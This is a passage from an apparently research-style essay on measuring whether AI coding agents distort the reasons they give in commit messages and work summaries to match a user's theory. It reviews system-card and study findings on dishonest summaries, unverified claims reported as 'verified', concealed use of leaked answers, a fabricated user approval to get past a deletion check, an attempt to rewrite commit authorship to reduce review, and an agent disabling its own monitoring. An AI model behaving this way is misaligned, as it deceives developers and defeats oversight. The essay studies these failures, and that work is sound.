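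The main experiment gives a better estimate, although it combines the user's opinion with a second kind of hint, a tag marking a wrong answer as verified. The models chose the hinted answer in 1,281 trials and did not mention the hint in 382 (30%) of them. They almost certainly omitted it more often than that under ordinary prompts, because about a third of all trials included an instruction to report any hints, which the models always followed.

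These numbers depend on a keyword search that counted common words such as "notice" and "observe" as mentions, and nobody checked the results by hand. Mehta also concludes that the models deliberately left out the hints, because in 99.4% of responses to a follow-up question after ordinary prompts, they said they had noticed the hint. That inference is weak, since the models could tell from the question that there might have been one. Models instructed to look for hints in questions that had none still reported them in 68.2% of 220 trials.

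The hints changed the answers, so this is not a reason shift in the strict sense. The explanations left out part of what caused the change. A coding agent could make the same omission in a decision record if it chose the database its user likes and justified the choice by performance, without mentioning the user's preference. Every statement in the record might be true, but a later developer would not learn why the project chose that database.

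### Reasoning that supports the user's answer

Asking a model to reason before it answers makes it more likely to resist a wrong suggestion, but also lets it justify accepting one. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both effects in six older or small models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 3,100 questions with a correct answer and about as many on matters of judgement. Each model was given a neutral prompt, a prompt with a suggestion from the user and a prompt with a suggestion attributed to an expert. The suggestion always differed from the model's neutral answer.

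Reasoning usually made models less likely to switch to the user's wrong answer. On questions that Qwen 2.5 7B had answered correctly under the neutral prompt, it switched 38.3% of the time without reasoning and 8.2% of the time with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, as its rate rose from 8.1% to 17.2% with reasoning.

When the three open models reasoned and still sided with the suggestion, their arguments had recognizable faults. On factual questions, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, before the model gave the suggested one. Less often, the model miscalculated or invented a fact. On matters of judgement, it tended to list the advantages of the suggested side and ignore the drawbacks. The length, grammar and emotional tone of the text were much the same as without the suggestion, so a reader couldn't rely on style to spot the problem.

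Feng and colleagues labelled these faults only in answers that followed the suggestion, so ordinary wrong answers may contain many of them too. One-sided arguments also occur without sycophancy. In the study by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, models asked to explain design decisions rarely discussed weaknesses, although no user had expressed a preference.

The researchers also tracked how the open models' leanings changed during the reasoning. A language model gives each possible next word a score called a logit. At intervals of a tenth of the text, they estimated

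ΔL = logit(neutral answer) − logit(suggested answer).

A positive ΔL means that the model leans toward the answer it gave without the suggestion. When a model resisted the suggestion in its direct answer but gave in after reasoning, ΔL started positive and moved toward the suggested answer. The researchers selected these cases by their final answer, so the final lean is expected and the starting value is more informative. The positive start suggests that the reasoning may have helped to change the answer, and that the model wasn't just justifying an answer it had already settled on.

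In this experiment, too, the decision and the account of it changed together. An agent explaining a decision already made might argue just as one-sidedly for a reason that had played no part in the decision.

### What users notice

Users might not notice when an assistant repeatedly agrees with their mistaken diagnosis. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices to debug two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Participants used a different chatbot for each program, one that validated their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The researchers designed the two to behave alike when the user had no misconception.

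With the agreeable chatbot, participants corrected fewer of their mistaken beliefs, relied more on unhelpful advice and did significantly worse at the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The researchers designed the chatbot to agree, so the experiment doesn't show how often models do so on their own. Experienced programmers might also be more alert. But these participants could see that their programs were still performing badly, and the user in the checkout example would not get that warning.

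## AI companies' own tests of how honestly their models summarise coding work

AI companies can test a model before release and review how their own staff use it. Anthropic publishes some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Two of its 2026 cards include a test in which every model describes the same coding sessions, so differences between the summaries can't come from differences in the work. The test measures whether a model admits failures but doesn't check the reasons it gives for them.

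### The coding-summary test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes the basic test, in which Anthropic gives the model the transcript of a coding session that went partly wrong and presents it as the model's own work so far. The session might include failing tests, a requested feature that was never built, or a design decision made without the user's approval. In a final message, the user asks for a status report or a pull request description but doesn't ask whether anything went wrong. The summary counts as dishonest if the model doesn't raise the problem itself.

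Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, adds that the sessions come from earlier training runs. Anthropic chose sessions in which the model in training had misled the user in its final summary. Neither card's account of the test gives the number of sessions or says who judges the summaries.

The May card states the rates for Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. The June card presents its rates in a chart, and Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a blog post from a marketing agency, lists them:

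| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 27.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

The agency's figure for Opus 4.8 matches the one in the May card, which is some reason to trust its other figures. Its list also fits Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as slightly worse than Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that previous Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, but that can't be true of Mythos Preview, whose rate was 27.6%.

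Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the gap between them needs an explanation. Some requests to Fable 5 trigger a safety filter and go to Opus 4.8 instead, which would pull Fable's rate toward 3.7%. But if Opus 4.8 performed as usual on those sessions, the share going to it would have to be

(6.0 − 4.6) / (6.0 − 3.7) = 0.61.

That seems too high. Digital Applied puts the share at 20.9% on the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Chance probably explains much of the gap and may also explain part of the difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

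### Why the older models score so badly

The drop from 65.2% to about 5% is too large to put down to chance, but the choice of sessions may exaggerate it. Suppose an older model misleads users in 30% of failed sessions. It does so 90% of the time in the fifth of sessions that tempt it most, and 15% of the time in the rest. If testers keep only sessions in which it misled the user, the tempting ones make up 60% of the set. Running the same model again on that set gives a rate of

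0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60.

A newer model that also misleads users 30% of the time, but in unrelated situations, would score only 30% on this set. It would look twice as honest as the older model, even though both mislead users equally often.

Anthropic doesn't say which models produced the sessions, so it is unclear whether Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had this disadvantage. It does acknowledge the effect for another honesty test in the June card, one built from cases where Opus 4.6 had invented a tool's output.

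Training could also have lowered the newer models' rates. In May, Anthropic wrote that it believed this test and several related ones differed significantly from anything in the training data. But the test's sessions come from training runs, so newer models may have been trained on similar tasks. A company that finds its models misleading users also has good reason to train them not to. Users would benefit only if the improvement carried over to other kinds of session.

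Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, omits the coding-summary test but includes a related measure, a classifier that flags training episodes in which the model's final report clearly contradicts what it did. In environments that the older models had also trained in, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are low partly because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases.

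Newer models did better on both measures. The improvement is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the test. Opus 4.6's rate is about three times that of Mythos 5.1 in the training episodes, and nearly nine times that of Mythos 5 in the summary test. Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.6 in the summary test but better in the training episodes.

Testers found that the models released in November communicated more clearly than earlier versions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but a clear summary can still be false.

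### A user who expects good news

Anthropic requests the summary with either a neutral prompt or one that begins, "Looks like you did a great job!" Comparing the two could show whether a satisfied user makes a model less likely to report a failure, which would be a sycophantic form of overclaiming. However, neither card's discussion separates the results by wording.

The overall rates still limit how large the effect of praise could be. If half the requests contained praise, each overall rate is the average of the rate for neutral requests and the rate for requests with praise. For Opus 4.8, the rate with praise could be at most 7.4%, if the neutral rate was zero. For Sonnet 4.6, it could be as high as 100%, if the neutral rate was 30.4%. Praise therefore can't have had much effect on Opus 4.8 in this test, but it might have strongly affected the older models.

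Praise also doesn't indicate which cause the user has in mind. A summary that attributed the checkout failures to a race condition would probably pass, since it would still report the failures. The test could be used to check for a reason shift if the user's last message named a cause instead of praising the work.

Anthropic's general sycophancy scores don't fill this gap. The scores in the September card come from an automated audit in which one model plays the user in simulated scenarios and another scores the results. Anthropic defines sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", and Mythos 5.1 scored better than earlier models. The score is an average over about 4,100 investigations on every kind of subject, and the card gives no separate result for written records. The message "Fix race condition in checkout" contains no praise or apology, and a judge who saw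 only the message could not tell that it agrees with the user.

The September card also reports a less encouraging result on MASK, a benchmark that finds out what a model believes and then tests whether it will say the opposite under pressure. Mythos 5.1 contradicted its own beliefs more often than other recent Claude models. It mostly did so when the developer's instructions called for a false claim, such as that the moon landing was faked, and its reasoning treated the claim as low-harm. A model could easily consider a wrong cause in a commit message just as harmless.

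### Mistakes in 886 everyday uses

To avoid the artificial set-up of these tests, mistakes can be looked for in everyday work. For the June card, Anthropic used Claude to search 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 for mistakes. In 41 cases (4.6%), the largest group the card describes, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 (1.8%) it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 3 (0.3%) it invented important details.

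One user asked the model to monitor a software release. The model reported that everything looked healthy, but it had searched for only one type of error while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. Later, its explanation of the incident included an alert that had fired about three and a half minutes before the release. It had taken the alert from another agent's notes without checking whether the timing made sense.

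Another user was looking for bugs in a system for storing passwords and keys. The model wrote that two credentials with the same name could collide, making it "indeterminate" which one the system used. It had opened a session to test this but never ran anything in it. When the user asked for proof, the model admitted that "indeterminate" implied an observation it had never made.

Both are false technical explanations, but neither looks sycophantic. In each case the user questioned the explanation, and the model withdrew it after looking at the evidence.

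A third user asked for a rebuilt revenue report. The model ran some preliminary checks and wrote that the new version was "verified end-to-end", although it had never run the report. The report failed as soon as the user tried it.

These cases were among the worst, but the model made a similar claim in a session that Anthropic chose as typical. It described a pull request as verified by that night's run, although it had changed the code after the run.

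The counts are probably too low, because Claude looked only for clear, fixable problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, and it may have missed false claims that nobody challenged. The rates also aren't comparable with those from the summary test, because every session in that test contained a failure. If one in ten of the 886 uses contained a failure worth reporting, and all 16 false reports came from those, the rate would be 18%, three times Mythos 5's rate in the summary test.

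The review also found an attempt to falsify a project's history. A pull request needed two human approvals because an agent had written its commits. Following a note it had saved in an earlier session, the model tried to replace those commits with one that named the user as author, which would have reduced the requirement to one approval. A permission check stopped it.

Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5.1 also found invented approvals. In one case, a safety check required the user's explicit permission to delete something, and the model made up a quotation in which the user gave it. Anthropic found this and other ways of getting around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. As with the invented answers in the decisions file described earlier, a later reader would have had no reason to doubt the quotation.

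OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Answers copied without credit

Models that admit failing tests may still conceal where their work came from. In another test from the September card, Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions had leaked into the project, for example in a reverted commit. The models could use the solution without breaking out of the test environment, and Anthropic checked whether they told the user where they had found it.

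Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time. Anthropic calculated the rate both for all attempts and for only those in which the model found the answer, but the text doesn't specify which rate was 70.1%. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had lower rates, but the sample was too small to establish a difference. Both had seemed very honest in the summary test, so a low rate of dishonesty on that test is evidently a poor guide to how often a model will make this kind of omission.

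If somebody undid the earlier fix because it broke another feature, a commit message that presents the code as new, without mentioning the old fix, would hide that history from later developers.

In an experiment reported in the June card, Anthropic asked models to solve problems using its internal systems, where they could come across leaked answers. Some received a standard prompt, and others received one that called the use of leaked information "cheating". Among models that had seen a leak, those given the "cheating" prompt were less likely to mention the leaked information in their explanations.

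The label gave the models a reason to hide what they had done, and their accounts became less complete. But the warning may also have changed how they solved the problems, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of having a reason to hide. Nearly all of the models admitted seeing the leak when asked directly in a follow-up message. Even when a third prompt told the models in advance to report any leak, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of the relevant episodes.

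### Reasons that suit a reader

Anthropic reported in the June card that Mythos 5 was generally more likely than Opus 4.8 to present defects as deliberate choices. In one test, a script for analysing user data counted missing ages as zero, which lowered the average age. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them a "convention", although it also warned that they skewed the results.

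Calling a bug a convention suggests that it was intentional, which may be untrue, and could lead a later developer to preserve it. The model may have been trying to be polite about the user's code, but the test doesn't show this because it lacks a comparison in which the user says the script is somebody else's or calls it badly written.

In a training episode, a coding agent found the expected solution in a project's Git history and used it to choose a name. In its visible reasoning, the agent justified the name because it matched the solution and was reasonably concise. Its final report didn't mention the solution. Anthropic then used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and the output suggested that the agent was presenting an attempt to satisfy a grader as good engineering. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent things, so the omission from the report is stronger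 evidence than the tool's output.

Models that suspect a test may also give a more careful account than they would an ordinary user. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says Anthropic's November card reports signs that Mythos 5.2 recognised a test and let this shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that Anthropic doesn't show how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. These figures come from the general audit, but a session full of failing tests followed by a request for a summary might look just as suspicious to a model.

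In an experiment on Mythos 5, Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to suppress the idea that a grader would assess its work. According to Digital Applied, the code stayed essentially the same, but the model less often described minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own transparency or wrote "as you asked".

This is the company result closest to a reason shift, because the model's account changed while its work stayed much the same. However, the influence came from an imagined grader rather than a user with a theory. It may also be weaker in ordinary use, since Digital Applied puts hidden awareness of a grader at about 3% in real coding sessions, compared with 24% in the training environments most open to cheating. Still, "as you asked" is a stated reason, and a developer who reads it in a pull request will assume that the user made the choice. Digital Applied doesn't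 report how often that was true.

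## How to measure whether the user's preference changes the stated reason

The proposed experiment below tests directly for a reason shift. An agent gets the same finished work several times, and only the user's stated belief changes. The results for the checkout example are invented.

### A fixed-log experiment

1. Collect finished sessions in which the log supports one cause. People who haven't seen the user's messages read each log and write down the cause before the experiment begins. For the checkout session, they would write that the payment service was slow and the timeout too short.
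2. Freeze each session after the last test, just before the agent writes its record. If the original user had a theory, cut it, along with any remarks in which the agent repeats it.
3. Make three copies that differ only in the user's final message. One user adds "I think it was a race condition", another adds "I think the payment service was slow", and a third offers no theory. All three ask the agent to commit the work.
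4. Have the agent write the record in a single reply, without tools, so that it can't do any more work.
5. Shuffle the records and give them to judges who can't see the user's message. The judges label the cause that each record states.

For two competing reasons A and B, the shift is

shift = P(A stated | user prefers A) − P(A stated | user prefers B).

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) makes a similar comparison. It attaches opposite opinions to the same question and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two agreement rates. For commit messages, the difference between the rates is easier to interpret because it gives the number of extra false records per hundred. A ratio would give false-record rates of 46% and 6% the same score as rates of 4.6% and 0.6%.

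*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also gives every model the same fixed context and question within each condition, so its results can be compared in pairs. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested chatbots that had a profile of the user. When it reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of responses also reversed. That analysis seems to have started from responses already known to be sycophantic, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably lower.

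### Choosing the messages and the sessions

Putting the user's opinion in the last message ensures that it didn't affect the work. Users more often give their theory at the start, so a second version could put the same sentence in the first message and leave the tool calls unchanged. The session might then look odd, because the agent would be trying a lock for a user who blames the payment service.

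The user should express an opinion rather than give an order. If the user says "Commit this as the race condition fix", an agent that complies may only be following an instruction about wording. Orders also have a stronger effect: when Bhalla and Gligorić asked Llama 4 Scout which of two answers was better, firmly worded imperatives gave a score of 1.83, while questions had almost no effect however certain they sounded. In an experiment on records, researchers could vary the user's confidence from "I wonder if" to "I'm certain" and report the results for each level separately.

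The wrong theory also has to be believable. If the user blamed the checkout failures on the colour of the button, almost any agent would ignore the theory and the shift would be close to zero. For multiple-choice questions, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* had a separate model score the wrong answers and used the most plausible one. Researchers could choose a wrong cause for each log in the same way.

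Some sessions should support the user's theory. Without them, an agent that contradicted everybody would look ideal.

Chat results are a poor substitute for testing the records themselves. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tested 18 models on 349 factual claims and found that every model deferred more when the user assigned a task than when the user discussed the claim. A score of 20 means that the support expressed in the answer moves about a fifth as far as the user's stance. Claude Fable 5 scored about 0 in conversation and 19 on tasks. The study kept only prompts in which the truth clearly mattered to the user, so ordinary obedience is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A request for a commit message is a task, so a model that doesn't defer in chat could still put the user's theory in the commit message.

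### The checkout arithmetic

Suppose researchers run the experiment on 100 sessions like the checkout failure, and every log points to a slow payment service.

| User's theory | Records that state "race condition" |
|---|---|
| Race condition | 46 of 100 |
| Slow payment service | 6 of 100 |
| None | 10 of 100 |

The shift is 46 − 6 = 40 percentage points. The ten false records for users with no theory can't be due to the user's preference, so they are a baseline for honest error. Compared with that baseline, the agent writes 36 more false records when the user suspects a race and four fewer when the user blames the payment service.

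Each log produces one record for each user, so the researchers can also compare the records in pairs. Say that 42 logs produce "race condition" only for the user who suspects a race, 2 only for the user who blames the payment service, 4 for both and 52 for neither. The standard error of the shift is

√(42 + 2 − (42 − 2)² / 100) / 100 = 0.053,

so the 95% interval runs from about 30 to 50 points. Models vary from one run to the next, and some pairs would differ even if the user's opinion had no effect. But those differences should go both ways about equally often, and the chance of a split as uneven as 42 to 2 would be less than one in a billion.

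Pairing hardly narrows the interval in this example. Two separate groups of 100 logs with the same rates would give an interval of about 29 to 51. The advantage of using the same logs is that the shift can't come from one user having had harder bugs. If many of the logs came from the same project, the real uncertainty would be larger, and researchers should resample whole projects to calculate the interval.

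### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Judges make mistakes too. Let the judge's sensitivity be 0.90, meaning that it recognizes 90% of the records that really state a race condition. Let its specificity be 0.95, meaning that it correctly clears 95% of the others. If the true share is θ, the judge will report

p = 0.90θ + 0.05(1 − θ) = 0.85θ + 0.05.

Subtracting one condition's rate from another's cancels the 0.05, so the corrected shift is 40 / 0.85, or about 47 points. The corrected rates are about 48%, 1% and 6%. The interval widens to about 35 to 59 points, and would be wider if it allowed for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describe this correction, which comes from older work on estimating prevalence with an imperfect test.

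The calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate in every condition, which may not hold for commit messages. An honest record for the user who suspects a race condition may well mention that theory to reject it, as the accurate checkout message does. The judge could wrongly count such a record as false because it contains the words "race condition". Suppose the true rate of false records is 5% for both users, but the judge's specificity falls to 0.70 for records addressed to the user who suspects a race. The measured rate would be 33% for that user and about 9% for the other. The experiment would show a shift of 24 points when the true shift is zero, and the correction would raise it to 28.

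*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an even worse error in real data. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than another on a set of biology questions. The judge was much worse at grading the more accurate model, and a correction that assumed equal error rates put that model 33 points behind. The 95% interval excluded zero, so the wrong result looked reliable. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model. In the fixed-log experiment, that means labelling some records by hand in each condition.

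People could label everything in an experiment of this size. Three hundred commit messages at the median length that Horikawa and colleagues found for Claude Code would total roughly 22,000 words, which two people could read in a day or two. A model judge becomes useful for comparing many agents or longer decision records.

Labels with only two values would miss smaller changes, such as a record that calls the race condition "possible" for one user and "unlikely" for another. Botas and colleagues handle this by having judges estimate how probable a text makes a claim sound. They then fit a line for each claim:

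log-odds of the answer = α + β × log-odds of the user's message.

The score is 100 times the average slope β. Suppose one user sounds 10% sure that the cause is a race condition, and the record written for them makes that cause sound 3% likely. Another user sounds 90% sure, and their record makes it sound 10% likely. The log-odds differ by 4.39 between the users and by 1.28 between the records, so the slope is 0.29 and the score is 29. A judge who compared only the causes stated in the two records would find no change.

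### When the user's opinion is evidence

By the earlier calculation, the user's opinion raises the probability of a race in the checkout example only from about 1% to about 3%. A rational agent would name the payment service as the cause whatever the user's opinion, so none of the 40-point shift is justified. The experiment should therefore start with decisive logs.

When the log provides weaker evidence, the right answer can depend on the user's opinion. If the probability of a race condition were 40% after the tests, giving the user's opinion the same weight of 3 to 1 would raise it to 67%. An agent could then reasonably write that a race condition was the more likely cause, as long as it said that this conclusion rested partly on the user's opinion. To study such cases, researchers need a way to separate the user's influence from the evidence their opinion provides.

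*BASIL* isolates the effect of the user's opinion by having a model estimate a probability three times. The prompt first contains no opinion, then an opinion from a person identified only by a first name, and then the same opinion from the user. Any extra movement in the third estimate compared with the second counts as sycophancy. For GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion moved the estimates by 0.398 on the log-odds scale, but the same opinion from somebody else moved them by 0.323. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the total was 0.152, of which 0.069 was specific to the user. The tasks involved predicting how conversations would end and judging whether behaviour was moral or culturally acceptable, so these sizes may not carry over to commit messages.

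In the checkout experiment, a fourth copy could say "Sam thinks it was a race condition." If 34 records then named a race condition, 24 points of the 36-point rise over the baseline would come from hearing anyone's opinion, and the other 12 from the opinion being the user's. The 24 points would still be a problem, because Sam's opinion alone shouldn't outweigh 200 clean test runs. The split is only approximate because users may know their own shop better than Sam does, and mentioning Sam's view may hint that the user shares it.

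*BASIL* also measures how far a model departs from its own stated assumptions. For a hypothesis X and evidence E, it asks the model for the probabilities on the right-hand side of Bayes' rule and calculates what the model ought to conclude:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)].

The model's error is the gap between this result and its actual answer. The calculation gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, so in the weaker case above, a model that moved from 40% to 67% would be given an error of 27 points even if the opinion justified the whole shift. To use this measure for diagnoses, researchers would have to decide in advance how much weight to give a user's opinion, perhaps by checking how often users' theories turn out to be right.

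Asking for probabilities could also show whether the agent believes what it writes. Researchers could ask one copy of the frozen session for the probability of a race condition and have another copy write the commit message. If the agent put the probability at 3% and still wrote "Fix race condition", the user would have changed the record without changing the agent's stated belief. The two requests need separate copies because an agent that has just written "3%" may be more careful in its message.

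Another copy should give the user real evidence, such as a server log showing two requests overwriting the same order. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes a similar comparison on question-answering tasks. It presents an opinion without evidence, a reference note, and the content of that note stated as the user's opinion.

An agent that ignored the server log might show a very small shift only because it doesn't respond to any evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Claude Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's suggestion 21% of the time against 78%. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from apparently trustworthy sources only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, and half of the suggestions were correct.

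### Testing for a missing lock

An agent can please the user without stating a false cause by omitting that the lock made no difference. Judges could therefore also label whether each record mentions that result. The most useful comparison is between the records written for the two users with theories. The user who blames the payment service would welcome the result, and the user who suspects a race would not, although the second user needs it more.

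Some records will omit the lock just because they are short. To allow for this, the judges could also check for a fact that neither user has a reason to dislike, such as the number of test runs:

| Fact in the record | User blames payment service | User suspects a race | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lock made no difference | 38 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 24 |
| Number of test runs | 70 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 4 |

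In these invented results, reports to the user who suspects a race are slightly less detailed in general, but they omit the lock far more often than that would explain. The drop in mentions of the lock is 20 points larger than the general drop, and this difference is an estimate of selective omission. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured the share of all logged actions that a report leaves out. That measure couldn't show selective omission, because a missing lock counts the same as a missing file search.

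A score that only penalized false statements would reward the agent for not mentioning the lock. Yang and colleagues make this point about work reports in general. They suggest testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one that hedges too much, to see whether it can tell them apart. Researchers could test their judges the same way before the experiment, with a false, an accurate and a vague message for each log.

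### Changing the reader

The agent may write "race condition" because the user has persuaded it or because the user will read the record. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by keeping the user's theory the same and changing the reader. One version of the task would say that the user will read the record next, and the other would say that it goes only to a maintenance team that has never spoken to the user. If the user's theory shifted the stated reason by 40 points when the user was the reader and by 10 when the maintenance team was, the agent would mostly be writing to please the user. If the shift were 40 points in both versions, the agent would be giving the user's theory too much weight regardless of the reader.

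*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tried this with multiple-choice questions on two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models. The researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. To check whether the models had ignored the information about the reader, the researchers also gave them a side decision in which one option earned points only if the user received the reply.

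The result suggests that a change in the stated reason is more likely to come from misplaced trust than from a wish to please, but it doesn't settle the question for commit messages. The prompts stated that only factual correctness affected the models' score, which gave the models little reason to please anyone. The models also answered with a single letter, so they couldn't tactfully soften or omit a result as they could in a commit message.

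### Why the judges need validation

The judge's task in the main measure is fairly easy. People have already worked out the cause from the log, so the judge only has to read a short text and identify the cause it gives. It is harder to tell whether the agent also invents support for the user's theory, for example by writing that the lock reduced the failures. The judge then has to compare each claim with the log, and model judges vary greatly in how well they do this.

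Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector is the best of the checkers tested on agents' reports. It uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into claims and look for evidence in the log, guided by the kinds of false claim the researchers had found earlier. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, against 80.42% for the same model given the log and a plain request to find unfaithful claims. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases found, and macro-F1 averages it over faithful and unfaithful claims.) The 95% interval for the improvement was 9.71 to 15.49 points.

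The plain prompt missed about 40% of the unfaithful claims, while FaithDetector missed 13%. FaithDetector could also be too strict. In one case it flagged the claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't checked afterwards, although the command normally creates that file. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own annotations may share some of the detector's errors. They also don't report its accuracy on technical explanations separately, so it could be less accurate about causes than the overall figure suggests.

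Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had much less success with Claude Haiku 4.5. They used it to decide whether the log supported claims that simple rules couldn't match, then coded 99 of those claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model judged 67% of the claims supported, and the hand coding only 36%. The two agreed on 55.6% of claims, but with those proportions they would have agreed on 45.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore

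(0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185,

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 44 disagreements, 37 favoured the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reported the resulting rate of unsupported claims, 35.3%, but drew no conclusions from it.

An earlier attempt at hand coding allowed a "partial" verdict, and 77% of the judgements were "partial". Researchers labelling causes could have the same problem with a category such as "partly blames the race condition", so they should decide how to label borderline examples before they begin.

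The published counts make it possible to estimate how much of a real effect each judge would detect. Suppose one user's preference raised the share of records with an unsupported claim by 47 points. The judge would report that increase multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1):

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 0.87 | 0.98 | 40 points |
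| Plain prompt, GPT-6 Astra | 0.60 | 0.96 | 26 points |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge | 0.41 | 0.81 | 10 points |

These figures are rough because the judges worked on different claims and the 99 hand-coded claims were not a simple random sample. Still, a team that used the weakest judge without validating it could easily conclude that the user's preference hardly mattered.

Confident writing may be part of the reason model judges miss false claims of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that announced success although the task had failed, mostly in simulated customer service. When five models judged which runs were false successes and which were real, none scored above 0.65 on AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Three of the judges also scored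 failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion when the agent closed confidently than when it admitted failure.

Some of that gap is reasonable, because an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed. Removing the closing message raised the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only from 0.576 to 0.640, so confident language can't be the whole explanation. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83, but it was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, and its score fell to about 0.67 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks. The judges, which include GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also old by now.

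Researchers can check whether writing style sways their own judge by writing each test message in a confident and a cautious style without changing its facts. If the judge rates "This fixes the race condition" as better supported by the log than "This appears to fix the race condition", style is affecting its verdicts. That would distort the experiment if agents wrote more confidently for users who agreed with them.

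### What real sessions could add

Published sessions could supply the logs. Yang and colleagues note that the original task environments can't be restored from transcripts, so most of the work can't be rerun. The fixed-log experiment avoids this problem because the agent only writes about finished work. However, it needs well-documented sessions, and bugs with a clear cause in the log may be easier than average. Agents could be more willing to adopt the user's theory when the evidence is messy.

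Researchers could also use real sessions to estimate how often the problem would arise. They could record how often users volunteer a cause, how confident they sound and how often the log contradicts them. Suppose that in 5% of sessions, the user gives a wrong theory that the log contradicts. In the checkout example, such a theory adds 42 false records per hundred after correcting for the judge's errors, so about 2% of all records would contain a false cause because of the user. A project with 10,000 agent commits would have about 200 such records.

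Comparing real sessions would be less informative than an experiment, because users who are sure of a theory may have harder bugs, or may be experts who are usually right. Either could produce a correlation between users' theories and the agents' records. The comparison would still show whether the shift found in an experiment was plausible in ordinary use.

### Preferences that already shaped the work

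A test that uses a frozen log doesn't measure any influence the user had on the investigation. This influence could be large, since most agents solved fewer programming tasks when Wu and colleagues planted wrong suggestions in them.

To include it, researchers could have agents do the work from the beginning for each kind of user, then swap the users before the agent writes the record. They would need tasks that can be run repeatedly, such as benchmark problems, instead of published sessions. Invented results for the number of records per hundred that name a race condition might look like this:

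| | Record for the user who suspects a race | Record for the user who blames the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Work done for the user who suspects a race | 70 | 30 |
| Work done for the user who blames the payment service | 45 | 5 |

The total difference between the two users is 70 − 5 = 65 points. Changing only the reader of the finished work accounts for 40 of those points. This is the reason shift. The other 25 points come from the work itself.

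Some of those 25 points may come from honest reports of bad investigations. If the agent tested only locks and the failures happened to stop, the log would give it some grounds for naming a race condition, and a judge comparing the record with the log might find nothing wrong. The swap would still reveal the problem, because the agent working for the other user would have found the slow payment service.

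## Training that rewards flattering records and training that rewards accurate ones

If an experiment like the one above found a reason shift, the agent's training would be the natural place to look for the cause. Developers reward models for giving answers that people like and for finishing tasks, and either reward could distort a record. Several newer methods reward honest reports directly. So far they have mostly taught models to admit to breaking rules and having hidden goals, and it is much less clear that they would stop an agent from adopting the user's theory.

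### Ratings that favour agreement

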